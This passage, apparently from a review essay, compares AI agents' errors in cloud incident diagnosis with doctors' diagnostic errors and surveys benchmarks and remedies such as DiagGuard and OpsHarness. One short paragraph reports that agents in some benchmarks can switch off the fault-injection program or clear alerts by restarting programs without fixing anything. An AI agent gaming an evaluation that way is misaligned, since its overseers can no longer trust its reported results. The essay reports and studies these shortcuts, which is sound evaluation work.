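The weaker models failed in more ways at once, often because an early mistake led to others. Sebin and colleagues call poor checking "fatal" and the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but their summary also lists it among the errors from which an agent can recover. Poor checking can make failure more likely without making it certain, so "fatal" is probably too strong.

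Sebin and colleagues also found repeated steps in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Their count included useful repetition, such as querying a metric again to see whether a service was recovering. Riddell and colleagues found that repetition predicts failure, but they counted repeated planning that held up the investigation.

### How agents' errors compare with people's

Graber and colleagues divided doctors' thinking errors into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. Braun and colleagues explain that faulty synthesis includes errors in both processing information and verifying conclusions. An agent that never gathers a piece of evidence makes a data-gathering error, and one that misreads or overrides it makes a synthesis error. Synthesis errors were the most common among the doctors. Lu and colleagues report that they were also the most common for Sonnet,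 which mostly misread evidence, while Qwen mostly failed to gather it. They attribute Qwen's omissions partly to weaker knowledge of the field, a cause that was uncommon among the doctors.

Doctors make similar errors. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals and found diagnostic errors in 52. In those 52 cases, doctors often failed to consider the correct diagnosis (77%), order appropriate tests (60%) or act on critical findings from the physical examination (58%). Doctors also misjudge how important a finding is, according to *The Hospitalist* magazine's account of a study by Graber and colleagues. Agents make the same mistake when they blame the service with the most obvious symptoms. The rates for doctors and agents aren't comparable, because the reviewers used different definitions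 and examined different kinds of cases.

Agents that leave the path and return to it also resemble Rudolph's vagabonding anaesthetists, who moved between diagnoses without testing any properly. Qwen, which tends to follow one trace after another, is more like the fixated trainees, who kept repeating the same treatment.

Agents seem to resist a wrong initial diagnosis better than people do. In the simulated heart attack, the family doctor's wrong diagnosis misled most of the students. When Tseng and colleagues gave agents tickets that blamed the wrong network device, the agents scored 0.96 out of 1 on average, about the same as the 0.93 they scored with accurate tickets. But the network task was easier, because the faults produced signs that the agents could observe directly, such as a stopped program or a missing route, and ordinary checks exposed the ticket's mistake.

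Other errors have no clear counterpart in the medical studies. Sebin and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's actions did not match its reasoning in 94% of its trajectories. For example, the model might describe a correct plan and then run an unrelated or redundant command. Kimi K2 sometimes abandoned an incident to debug its own investigation scripts. Agents can also create false symptoms. *Cloud-OpsBench* describes agents that tested a connection on the wrong port, received a real failure message and used it to support a wrong diagnosis.

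Premature closure and anchoring explain only some of these mistakes. In the failed runs that Lu and colleagues studied, agents kept an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence in 28% of runs with Sonnet and 35% with Qwen. They blamed the wrong side of a call in 86% of runs with Sonnet and 62% with Qwen. The researchers had no separate label for stopping too soon, and agents might have found some of the missing evidence if they had continued. But reading more traces may not help an agent that thinks the checkout service is slow when it is only waiting for the payments service, because the agent can misread each new trace in the same way.

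### Errors that a vague report may encourage

Mull's review of a medical case that ended badly lists vague symptoms among the factors that increase the risk of diagnostic error. The evidence for agents is more limited. Lu and colleagues didn't vary how much the agents knew at the start, and every case contained a fault, so we can't tell from their figures which errors become more common when the problem is unspecified.

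Vague reports seem likely to make some mistakes more common, though this is inference. The shop's node alert gives the disk's normal response time and the time the trouble began. "The shop's pages are slow today" gives neither, so an agent has to look for both and may fail to do so. Agents given vague reports should therefore more often fail to compare what they see with normal behaviour or to check timing. The node alert also names the machine to examine. Without that information, an agent has to choose where to start, and it may choose whatever stands out most, such as the advertising errors.

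A vague report can give an agent more calls to misread, even if its chance of misreading each one stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of misreading each call in a propagation path, and that the mistakes are independent. It would misread at least one call 10% of the time if it started one call away from the fault, but 34% of the time if it started four calls away (1 − 0.9⁴). Qwen's lower accuracy on distant faults fits this pattern. Sonnet's accuracy didn't decline steadily with distance, so a stronger model may make fewer such mistakes or correct them along the way.

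A vague report could reduce anchoring because it contains no false theory for the agent to adopt, or increase it because the agent has less evidence on which to base its own first guess.

Tseng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of vagueness. They gave agents two versions of a ticket about the same healthy networks. In both, the reporter admitted being unsure of the cause, but only one version included details the agent could check, such as network addresses and device names. Without those details, false diagnoses rose from 35% to 47% of the runs that produced an answer. The agents often disproved the reported symptom and then kept searching until they found a harmless condition to blame. This is direct evidence, though only for healthy networks, that missing detail makes agents more likely to mistake normal behaviour for a fault.

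The evidence is weaker for real faults. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench*, which uses sparse incident reports, a model recognised that file uploads had failed but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. Sparse information could plausibly explain such answers, but the benchmark has no fuller reports of the same incidents for comparison.

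## Do remedies for human diagnostic error help AI agents?

Doctors are often advised to avoid diagnostic errors by listing the alternatives, learning the common biases, taking a second look, and following a checklist. Researchers have tried versions of all four on agents, which are convenient to test because they can investigate the same incident twice without remembering the first attempt.

### Listing alternatives and warning of known errors

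*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 335 incidents in OpenRCA, a benchmark with telemetry from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. All five used the same harness, in which a "controller" agent reasons about the incident and sends written instructions to an "executor" agent, which writes and runs the code that reads the telemetry. A diagnosis counted as fully correct only if it had the right component, time and reason. The models gave fully correct diagnoses in 3.9–12.5% of incidents.

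The researchers sorted the failures into 12 kinds. The most common, in 71% of runs, was giving the data a meaning they didn't have. In 64% of runs the agent skipped a relevant component or metric, and in 40% it mistook a symptom for the cause.

They then tried two remedies on one model, Claude Sonnet 4, using 70 of the bank's incidents. The first was a template that made the controller write down a hypothesis for each category of metric. This led the agent to consider metrics it had previously ignored, such as memory use. But it misread the new data about as often as the old, and its diagnoses did not meaningfully improve. The second was a description of common mistakes, such as skipping the network metrics or accepting the first anomaly as the root cause. The agent mentioned these warnings in its reasoning but still made the same mistakes.

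The test was small and used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest accuracy of the five. It had fully diagnosed only 4.4% of the bank's incidents, and at that rate it would diagnose about three in 70. Even if a remedy had doubled that number, nobody could have distinguished the gain from luck. The finding about misreading is more reliable. The model misread data in about 80% of its runs on the full benchmark, so a large improvement would have been easy to see.

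*CogBias* (2026) notes that anchoring also persists in human experiments, even when experimenters warn participants about it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchoring number or to reason step by step. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), more reasoning didn't reduce anchoring either. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering did reduce it on all five test questions, but five questions are too few for a statistically significant result.

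The safety prompt in the medical tests made models commit to an answer less often, but a model can abstain more without interpreting the evidence any better. Instructions seem to change what a model will do more easily than how well it interprets a graph.

Kim and colleagues had somewhat more success when they changed the harness. They gave the controller the executor's code and full output as well as its written summary, and gave the executor more of the controller's reasoning. Communication failures fell by up to 15 percentage points, and runs became about a fifth shorter. But the number of correct diagnoses rose only slightly. On a set of bank incidents, GPT-5 mini's fully correct diagnoses went from zero to two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from one to three.

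### Keeping the reporter's theory separate

In the simulated heart attack, a family doctor's wrong guess misled most of the students. An obvious precaution is to ask someone who hasn't heard the guess. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes this precaution when diagnosing software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The system rewrites each ticket to contain only the observed symptoms. If the person who filed the ticket suggested a cause, only one agent sees that suggestion, and it has to look for evidence both for and against it. Up to four other agents investigate in parallel using different methods.

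In one incident, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a forbidden drop-off. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. A single agent that read the original ticket followed this theory in all three of its hypotheses and missed the fault. Other agents read a rewritten ticket that left out the theory, and one of them found that the excess speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. It could find this only because the rewritten ticket still mentioned the speed.

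The reporter's theory was sometimes useful. In another incident, only the agent assigned to check it produced the right explanation. In a third, the theory was wrong, but the agent found the real fault while looking for evidence against it.

The system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with eight for the single agent. Its median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The two extra cases can't be attributed entirely to separating the theory, because only six of the tickets contained one and the system also had several agents and a much larger budget. The system ranked a hypothesis higher when several agents agreed on it. In the ramp incident, only one agent found the correct explanation, so it ranked third.

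### A second look

Lu and colleagues turned their list of agents' errors into DiagGuard, a set of safeguards with two parts, neither of which contains the correct diagnosis. The Grounder gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, so that it knows what it could examine. The Verifier has the agent go through a list of checks before it starts and reconcile its draft diagnosis with the evidence before it commits.

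The researchers added DiagGuard to six agent harnesses, using two models and two benchmarks that had not been used to compile the list of errors. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. Twelve of them used only 57 incidents, so the smallest gain was two more correct diagnoses and the largest was 20. The harness with the largest gain had made only two correct diagnoses without DiagGuard. ThinkDepth.ai, which was already among the best, gained 3.5 to 9 points.

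In the incident where an agent had blamed a noisy advertising service for a slow storage disk, an agent with DiagGuard went on to examine the storage machines and found the fault.

Lu and colleagues also tested each part separately, running one harness and model five times on 400 incidents.

| Safeguards | Correct service named | Correct in at least one of five runs | Tokens per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
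| None | 43.5% | 62.3% | 177,000 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 65.8% | 344,000 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 67.3% | 212,000 |
| Both | 52.5% | 73.0% | 319,000 |

The two parts helped about equally, and together they gained roughly the sum of their separate gains. The last column measures effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The Verifier alone used the most tokens and gained the least, which suggests that extra effort doesn't explain the improvement.

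Only part of this improvement can come from a second look, because the Grounder and half of the Verifier do all their work before the search. Nobody tested the final check on its own. The closest test is in *Cloud-OpsBench*, where one version of an agent reviewed its draft diagnosis against the evidence and could then investigate further. Accuracy rose from 81% to 84% on one application and from 55% to 57% on the other. The agent gathered all the required evidence no more often than it did without the review, although it used nearly 80% more tokens on the second application. These accuracy gains are far smaller than the one among the kidney specialists, who were given new data for their second look.

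DiagGuard significantly reduced seven of the 11 kinds of error that the researchers compared. With it, agents claimed a link between two services without testing it in 45% of runs, down from 57%, and abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result in 5%, down from 15%. But they blamed the wrong side of a call in 14% of runs, compared with 12% without DiagGuard, a difference small enough to be chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that the safeguards help agents collect evidence but not necessarily interpret it. Kim and colleagues found the same with their template.

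It is harder to explain why DiagGuard improved diagnoses when Kim and colleagues' warnings didn't. DiagGuard's checks arrive at particular moments, when the agent can still act on them, and the Grounder supplies information as well as advice. But Lu and colleagues used newer models and many more incidents, and asked agents only to name the right service. Their test could detect improvements that the earlier one would have missed.

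### Fixed procedures

In the debate about human diagnostic error, Croskerry's side favours checklists and fixed rules, and many companies write similar procedures for their engineers. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for people who run large data platforms. Each of the assistant's procedures covers a recurring fault and specifies what to inspect, what to do and what result to expect. The paper argues that this narrows the search and makes a model's behaviour more stable.

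*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built around procedures beat models left to investigate as they like. The researchers assembled RCAtlas, a set of 90 incidents from eight public data sets, after discarding cases with problems such as contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault. They ran three simple harnesses and five published agents, mostly on the same three mid-priced models from 2026. The table shows how often each program's first answer was the root cause, and what share of its model calls came at fixed points, regardless of what the model had decided.

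| Method | How it works | Calls fixed by the program | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes its own analysis code | 0% | 77% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 0% | 73% |
| One-shot | The model gets one package of evidence and answers | 0% | 65% |
| FoA | The agent follows a procedure chosen by type of fault | 51% | 53% |
| RCAgent | A main agent consults expert agents | 35% | 49% |
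| RCA-Agent | A controller instructs an executor | 29% | 43% |
| DecompRCA | The program picks candidates and the model ranks them | 100% | 28% |
| mABC | Agents with set roles follow the chain of calls and vote | at least 10% | 16% |

Kim and colleagues studied the harness RCA-Agent and blamed it, rather than the models, for the most common failures, because all five models shared them. Their experiment couldn't establish this, since it had no second harness for comparison, but Bi and colleagues' results support their explanation. With the model GPT-6 Luna, RCA-Agent was right in 32% of cases and Codex in 69%. One reason for the gap is that RCA-Agent discards very long outputs, and Luna tends to print whole tables.

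The procedures in FoA (short for Flow-of-Action) depend on knowing the fault type. In the original design, the alert includes the type, such as "Network Issue", and the program picks the matching procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would give away part of the answer. The agent then had to describe the incident itself, and with Luna its description led to a generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. That procedure covers abnormal metrics, incoming requests and traces, but not logs. An agent told only that "the shop's pages are slow today" would also have to describe the problem before it could choose a procedure, and a vague description would lead it to a generic procedure.

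One incident in an online shop shows the harm this can do. A configuration fault had cut the inventory service off from the programs that do its work, so the shopping cart's requests to it were refused. The inventory service stopped receiving requests and logged no errors of its own. The cart's error rate rose, and its log filled with errors about refused connections to inventory.

FoA followed its generic procedure, never opened the logs and blamed the cart. mABC also stopped at the cart, because it traced the chain of calls using the requests each service received, and inventory was receiving none. The SQL agent searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 refused connections. It then confirmed that inventory's requests had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to zero, and named the right service.

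This is a single case, from the data set where FoA did best. On the 12 incidents in that data set, FoA was right in 72% of runs and Codex in 67%, even though with Luna FoA used the generic procedure for 10 of them. Published agents with a larger share of fixed calls did not tend to be less accurate. One-shot also succeeded even though fixed rules choose all the evidence its model sees, so freedom may not be what matters. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the fixed steps from any one agent to see whether it improved. They also wrote FoA's 12 procedures themselves, following examples in the original paper, so a company's own procedures might work better.

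Other results support the same conclusion, however. In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, three general-purpose agents that could investigate freely named the right service in 78–80% of cases, while five agents designed for fault diagnosis did so in 43–53%. Imposed structure can also make a weak model less accurate. On the smaller of Riddell and colleagues' two systems, the smallest model had the right component among its three answers in 31% of cases when it answered in one pass, but in only 5% when it had to write a plan and carry it out.

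Bi and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge may still be useful and suggest offering procedures as optional guidance. *Cloud-OpsBench* had tried something similar, giving three models a guide distilled from another model's successful investigations. Average accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, and on one application Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 70% to 63%. The agent still had to work out which part of the guide applied without knowing the cause.

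### Knowledge of the particular system

The other remedy proposed for human diagnostic error, more knowledge, could also be applied to agents. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) compares today's agents to an engineer newly hired for each incident, who can't recognise a fault from past experience with that system.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpsHarness, which lets general-purpose agents learn from earlier incidents on the same system. After each diagnosis, a person supplies the true cause. The program then compares successful and failed investigations and records lessons, for example, that the number of database sessions varies with load and is not reliable evidence by itself. It keeps a change only if it helps on the incidents that prompted it and does not worsen results on others. The researchers trained it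 on the earliest 80% of incidents in two benchmarks and tested it on the rest, averaging results over four models.

| What the agent had | Correct |
|---|---|
| No help | 36.1% |
| Three successful investigations of similar incidents | 38.4% |
| General guidance and a description of the system | 41.4% |
| The same guidance, plus lessons from earlier incidents | 59.0% |

The lessons helped far more than the raw examples did, but some of the gain may come from patterns specific to the benchmarks. Bi and colleagues point out that RCAEval, one of the two benchmarks, injects faults into only five services per system, so an agent could learn which services are usually at fault. Real engineers also learn which machines break most often, but few real systems are that predictable.

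Past incidents can also become a new source of anchoring if an agent assumes that the current incident repeats an earlier one. *Diviner* (2026), which reports on an agent for large-scale infrastructure, describes a precaution against this. The agent may use earlier cases to suggest causes and checks, but it has to confirm any cause with evidence from the current incident.

### Bias or knowledge, again

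Taken together, these results seem to favor the view that diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge. Telling an agent about typical mistakes had no measurable effect, while giving it facts about the system helped a lot. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed a network-error counter because it had jumped the most. The counter was always noisy under load, and the true cause was an overloaded processor whose readings had changed much less. Lu and colleagues would call this error trusting the loudest signal, which sounds like a bias. Huang and colleagues call it missing knowledge, since an agent that knew the counter was noisy under load would have ignored it. Norman made much the same complaint about reviewers who find biases in doctors' records.

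DiagGuard supports the other side. It gives the agent no information about which faults are likely, yet accuracy rose everywhere. The agents must already have been able to do many of the checks and hadn't done them, like the students who knew the signs of a heart attack but didn't ask about them.

We can learn only a limited amount about doctors from these agents. The medical dispute is about knowledge of diseases, which a doctor can reuse from one patient to the next. A language model has probably read a great deal about failing disks, but it could not have learned from a textbook that this shop's advertising service logs errors every day. OpsHarness mostly supplies this kind of local knowledge. A doctor can also depart from a checklist when a patient doesn't fit it, whereas FoA's agent could not open the logs once it had the wrong procedure. Bi and colleagues' results are therefore a reason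 to be wary of programs that control an agent's search, but they are little evidence about checklists for people.

Agents can also be improved by replacing the model, a remedy that people lack. When Bi and colleagues switched from Luna to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the SQL agent and Codex became 14 to 18 percentage points more accurate while making fewer queries. Letting the same model reason for longer added only 2 to 4 points and took up to four times as long. But a stronger model may both know more and reason more carefully, so the switch doesn't show whether the weaker model lacked knowledge or care. A more direct test would be to tell one agent that advertising logs errors every day, give another a general warning about loud signals, and compare how often each blames advertising.

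## How much do current benchmarks tell the agent, and what happens when they tell less?

Benchmark builders usually settle part of the problem before the agent begins. An agent told that a system failed once between 09:00 and 09:30, in one of 14 components, doesn't have to decide whether anything is wrong, and it knows what a finished answer looks like.

### What the question gives away

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Kim and colleagues used to test their remedies, turns failure records from an annual contest in automated operations into written questions. A typical question gives a half-hour on a particular date, states that the system had one failure in that time, and asks for the component and the reason. If there were several failures, the question gives the number. The model answers in a fixed format, and the prompt lists every possible component and reason so that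 the model doesn't lose credit for describing the right cause in different words.

Engineers' own questions were usually unavailable, so a language model wrote the questions and people checked them. Three engineers discarded 77 of the 412 failures because the telemetry was missing, did not reveal the cause or pointed to a different one. Discarding these failures made the labels more reliable, but it meant the agent was never right to abstain.

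An agent that had the lists and guessed at random would fully answer roughly 4% of OpenRCA's questions about the bank and 3.5% of the questions across all three systems. This assumes that each half-hour contains one failure and that the seven kinds of question, which ask for the component, the reason, the start time or some combination of these, are equally common. For the bank, the lists give 14 possible components and eight possible reasons, and a start time counts as correct if it is within a minute of the true one. A random guess therefore gets the component right one time in 14, the reason one time in eight and the time about one time in 15.

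Claude 3.5, the best model in the original tests, answered 3.9% of the questions correctly when it read a sample of the telemetry directly, hardly better than guessing. Its score rose to 5.4% when engineers had picked out the useful metrics, and to 11.3% with the RCA-Agent harness. Newer models do better. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran the OpenRCA agent with GPT-5.2 and got 11% to 29% right, depending on the system.

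Knowing the half-hour can also mislead a model. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 a five-step procedure that favoured the component whose anomaly began earliest. On one set of 78 cases, 53% of the start times it predicted fell on the edge of the half-hour, where no fault could have begun. When they deleted the rule about the earliest anomaly, that share fell to 15% and the number of solved cases rose from 11 to 19. The comparison rests on one run. They suggest that the effects of the previous fault were often still visible when the half-hour began, but they did not test this. An engineer who found abnormal readings at the start of the half-hour would naturally check earlier readings too.

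The table compares OpenRCA with two benchmarks from 2026 that run live systems.

| What the agent learns | OpenRCA | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a fault | There always is | There always is | Faults keep arriving, without notice |
| How many faults | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| When | A half-hour window | The failure is under way | The agent infers it from alerts |
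| Possible causes | Lists of components and reasons | No list | No list |
| Form of the answer | Component, reason and time, or some of these | A written diagnosis, then a repair | Reports that name the service and the faulty code or setting, then repairs |

Some benchmarks give the agent more information than OpenRCA does. Methods tested on RCAEval normally read a window centred on the moment the testers injected the fault. Gopal and Krishnan found no other public benchmark that asks for the component, reason and start time without supplying that moment. Bi and colleagues' RCAtlas also supplies a flagged period and a list of candidates.

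Few benchmarks leave open whether there is a fault at all. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which concerns faults in agents' own runs, gives a model the record of a run that may have no fault and includes "No Fault" among 11 possible answers. The other ten answers still name the kinds of fault to look for.

### Simple rules that score well

A test can also be easy because the faulty component nearly always looks the worst. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks for this with a deliberately crude program. The program raises an alert when a metric passes its usual limit, a service becomes several times slower or error messages pile up in a log, and then blames the service with the most alerts. The paper compares it with the best published methods, none of which were language-model agents. The table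 shows how often the first answer was right on five of the 11 data sets.

| Data set | Counting alerts | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| Nezha, train-booking site | 93% | 87% |
| Nezha, online shop | 91% | 93% |
| RCAEval's second release, online shop | 47% | 14% |
| AIOps-2021, online retailer | 63% | 72% |
| Eadro, train-booking site | 81% | 99% |

Fang and colleagues then examined where symptoms appeared in 737 cases. In 68% of them, only the faulty service had a pronounced symptom. In 18%, no service had one. In the other 14%, another service looked worse than the faulty one, as with the slow disk in the invented shop. An agent that always trusts the most pronounced symptom could therefore do well on most of the older data, even though this was a common error in the failed runs that Lu and colleagues read.

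The crude program's largest lead in the table has a second explanation. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran the published method, BARO, on the same online shop. BARO ranked the disk activity of the shop's database first in 77 of 90 cases, whatever the fault was, but the true cause was among its first three answers in 88% of cases. The 14% therefore reflects this one tendency more than the difficulty of the faults.

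Hu and colleagues also found that counting alerts works better on some benchmarks than on others. On RCAEval's first release, their own version of the rule was right in only 39%, 38% and 5% of cases on the three applications, compared with 74%, 85% and 56% for BARO. On OpenRCA, the rule had the highest average score of the six methods they ran, but that score was only 0.19 out of 1, even with credit for partly correct answers. On PetShop, a third benchmark, a simple correlation method that came with the benchmark averaged 64%, while the best published method averaged 45%.

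A data error in RCAEval shows how well a method can score without using any telemetry. Fifty tables for one application contained a duplicated column heading, which caused a method called CIRCA to fail in 49 of them. In those 49, it raised no error and returned the components in column order, yet it scored 22% across the 50 cases. Only five services per system are ever at fault in RCAEval, so a program that always named the same one of the five would be right about 20% of the time. Bi and colleagues cite a study by Imad Buljić (2026) for similar evidence that guesses made without telemetry score highly on some benchmarks.

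Live benchmarks can contain other shortcuts. Clark and colleagues point out that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent can find the program that injects the fault and switch it off. In eight of ITBench's 18 repair tasks, a script that keeps restarting programs clears the alert without fixing anything. SREGym hides its injection program and checks the system's state directly.

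Fang and colleagues made a harder data set by injecting 9,152 faults into a train-booking system and keeping the 1,430 that noticeably affected users. Eleven published methods averaged 21% on it, and the best reached 37%. This selection makes sense for testing whether an agent can find causes, but it guarantees that something is wrong in every case. The thousands of discarded injections would be useful for testing whether an agent can tell if an odd reading matters to users.

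### Choosing from a list of options

SREGym doesn't supply a list of causes, but a harness can. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), who belong to the SREGym team, built a diagnostic program with no language-model agent. The program reads the system's settings, recent events, logs and resource use, and briefly summarizes each component. It then puts multiple-choice questions to Jev, a model that can only pick from the options it receives. Jev picks the component where the trouble probably started, and the program collects more evidence about it. Jev then classifies that component as the origin, a victim or unrelated, and picks the evidence that best supports the answer. The program uses these choices to fill in a report.

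The program attempted to diagnose 21 faults five times each and passed 80 of the 105 attempts (76%), with a median time of 14.6 seconds. The outcome never varied between attempts on the same fault, so the result amounts to 16 faults out of 21. This score isn't directly comparable with those of the agents in the original SREGym tests, which covered 90 problems and used a different model as the grader.

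In one fault, a program kept running out of memory. Its template allowed 256 megabytes, but a rule that rewrites programs' settings as they start had cut the limit to 16. Before Jev answered anything, its summary of the component included the mismatch and the name of a rule that could have caused it. Jev only had to select the component and choose "admission webhook", the technical name for such a rule, from a list of object types.

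Su and colleagues acknowledge that the part of the program that collects evidence did much of the diagnosis. Someone had decided in advance that a running program should match its template and that a mismatch was worth reporting. Choosing from a good list of options evidently takes little time and few resources once the list exists. But Jev can't choose the true cause if it isn't on the list.

### When the first odd thing is not the fault

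On a quiet test system, almost anything that looks wrong is connected to the fault. SREGym can remove this hint by starting two of its brief disturbances, or noises, at random every five minutes. Clark and colleagues ran four combinations of agent and model three times on each problem, with and without noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Successful repair, without → with noise |
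|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 73% → 63% | 76% → 76% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% → 59% | 64% → 62% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 62% → 52% | 79% → 61% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% → 38% | 40% → 42% |

Noise made every combination worse at diagnosis, by about ten percentage points for the three stronger ones. It affected repair less, except with Stratus and Sonnet. One reason is that an agent can repair a fault it has misdiagnosed. Repairs succeeded in 22–62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis, sometimes because the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes because it saw that the problem persisted and tried something else.

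The trajectories show that the noise led agents to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault (premature closure). In several cases they then found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it had nothing to do with the anomaly they were pursuing (anchoring).

Agents also blamed ordinary features of a system. In one problem, the storefront of a demonstration shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus blamed another service's low memory limit, while Claude Code blamed the system that records traces. Neither agent examined the storefront in any run. In another problem, a service could not log in to a database because the password was wrong. Agents saw that the basic connection worked but the login failed, which points to the password, yet they often blamed a shortage of memory. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still concluded that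 memory was the cause.

The most informative case resembles the slow disk in the invented shop. A faulty disk occasionally returned errors, and the databases that read from it crashed. Three agents tried the problem three times each without noise, and none of the nine diagnoses identified the kind of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, too many requests or an application that handled errors badly. They never proposed examining the disk, a standard step for an engineer who sees such errors.

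Thirteen of the 90 problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as failing hardware or several conditions that keep a slowdown going. Without noise, the three stronger combinations diagnosed and repaired the fault in 58–64% of runs on problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but in only 15–28% of runs on the 13 new ones. The exact figures for the new problems are uncertain because there are so few of them. Claude Code, for example, did better on them with noise (49%) than without it (28%), probably by chance. But the drop is large for all three combinations, which suggests that the older problems had become a poor guide to what agents can diagnose.

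### No incident report at all

*SRE-Marathon* gives the agent no opening report. A program wakes the agent every two minutes and gives it the alert history and the notes it has kept. About 60 faults arrive over an hour, each lasting four to 12 minutes, with about six active at any time. The agent has to work out which alerts belong together, which service is responsible and what to change. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

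For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for also naming the exact service and the faulty code or setting, and the last third for repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often completed the first step and sometimes the second, but almost never finished a repair while the fault was active. A method that did everything except repair would score 66.7, so even the best method must have lost points on the earlier steps too.

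The missing report can't explain all of it either, because the agent also has less than two minutes to act each time it wakes and faces far more faults than an engineer would normally meet in an hour. The schedule is meant to stress agents. The results show that current agents can't yet keep up with a continuous stream of faults, but they don't show how much a good incident report would have helped.

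### Varying the report in ORCA-Bench

*ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) varies how much information the agent gets at the start. Traversal, a company that sells AI for investigating incidents, built the benchmark with Columbia University and Cornell Tech. It uses a demonstration shop with 19 services, which produced more than 50 gigabytes of telemetry over six days. Agents can search the telemetry and read all the source code. Expert engineers checked the correct answer to every task.

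The 1,079 tasks differ in four ways. The reports range from a precise account of which service is failing to "users are reporting site issues". Detection may take minutes or many hours. A task may involve a single fault, a fault that sets off others, or several that overlap. Some tasks are controls, in which the right answer is that there is no incident.

At medium difficulty, the best of five frontier models found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, which begin with only a vague report, the best result was 10%. Models often named the most visible symptom instead of tracing it to its source, especially when several services separated the symptom from the fault. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of investigations.

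These scores are much lower than the 73% that Claude Code reached on SREGym, but the two benchmarks count success differently. Gong and colleagues require a diagnosis to identify every root cause. If a model had an independent 50% chance of finding each fault, it would find both causes of a double incident only a quarter of the time. SREGym's grader answers nine yes-or-no questions about a diagnosis and passes it if about seven of the answers are favourable. The fall from 25.3% to 10% is also between two levels of difficulty. If the hardest tasks also have longer delays or more overlapping faults, vaguer reports caused only part of the fall.

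The incident scores also leave out false alarms, so a model that blamed something in every task would lose no points on the incidents, however badly it did on the control tasks. This matters because telemetry often looks abnormal even when nothing is wrong. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* reports that in OpenRCA's bank data, the memory-cleaning logs of four servers looked anomalous in 82–87% of fault-free periods. Tseng and colleagues found that agents troubleshooting networks gave false diagnoses in up to 24% of healthy cases.

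Gong and colleagues argue that models would do even worse in a real company, where systems are larger and depend on unwritten knowledge. This is plausible, although engineers would probably give an agent some of that knowledge, as Huang and colleagues did with lessons from past incidents. Gong and colleagues also argue that better diagnosis will require purpose-built systems as well as better models. But Traversal has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the general-purpose agents that Bi and colleagues tested did better than five agents designed for diagnosis.

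### Bug reports with details removed

The cleanest way to measure the effect of missing information is to give agents the same problem with and without the details. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) did this with software bugs, using the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and versions of them that leave out information an agent needs. It separately tested whether agents could notice that something was missing, ask a useful question and use the answer.

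The models could not reliably tell a complete report from an incomplete one. When they did interact with a simulated user about an incomplete report, they obtained important information, and their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working alone. This gain is relative, so an agent that fixed 20 of 100 bugs without asking would fix about 35 at best. The models could therefore make good use of the missing details, and much of their difficulty lay in recognising that they needed them.

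*ClarEval* (2026) removes information from coding tasks by deleting the goal, deleting a necessary condition, or replacing exact terms with vague ones. Similar changes would turn a good incident report into a poor one. A good report might say, "Checkout has taken eight seconds per order since 14:05. It normally takes one." Leaving out the normal time removes a condition, and writing "slow" instead of "eight seconds" makes the report vague. If the report says only "checkout takes eight seconds", the agent has to work out whether this is a complaint.

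*ClarEval* instructs the agent to ask clarifying questions if a task is ambiguous or lacks important details. This tells the agent that details may be missing, much as a question about a particular half-hour tells it that there was a failure. The results can show whether an agent asks good questions after a reminder, but an engineer reporting an incident is unlikely to include one.

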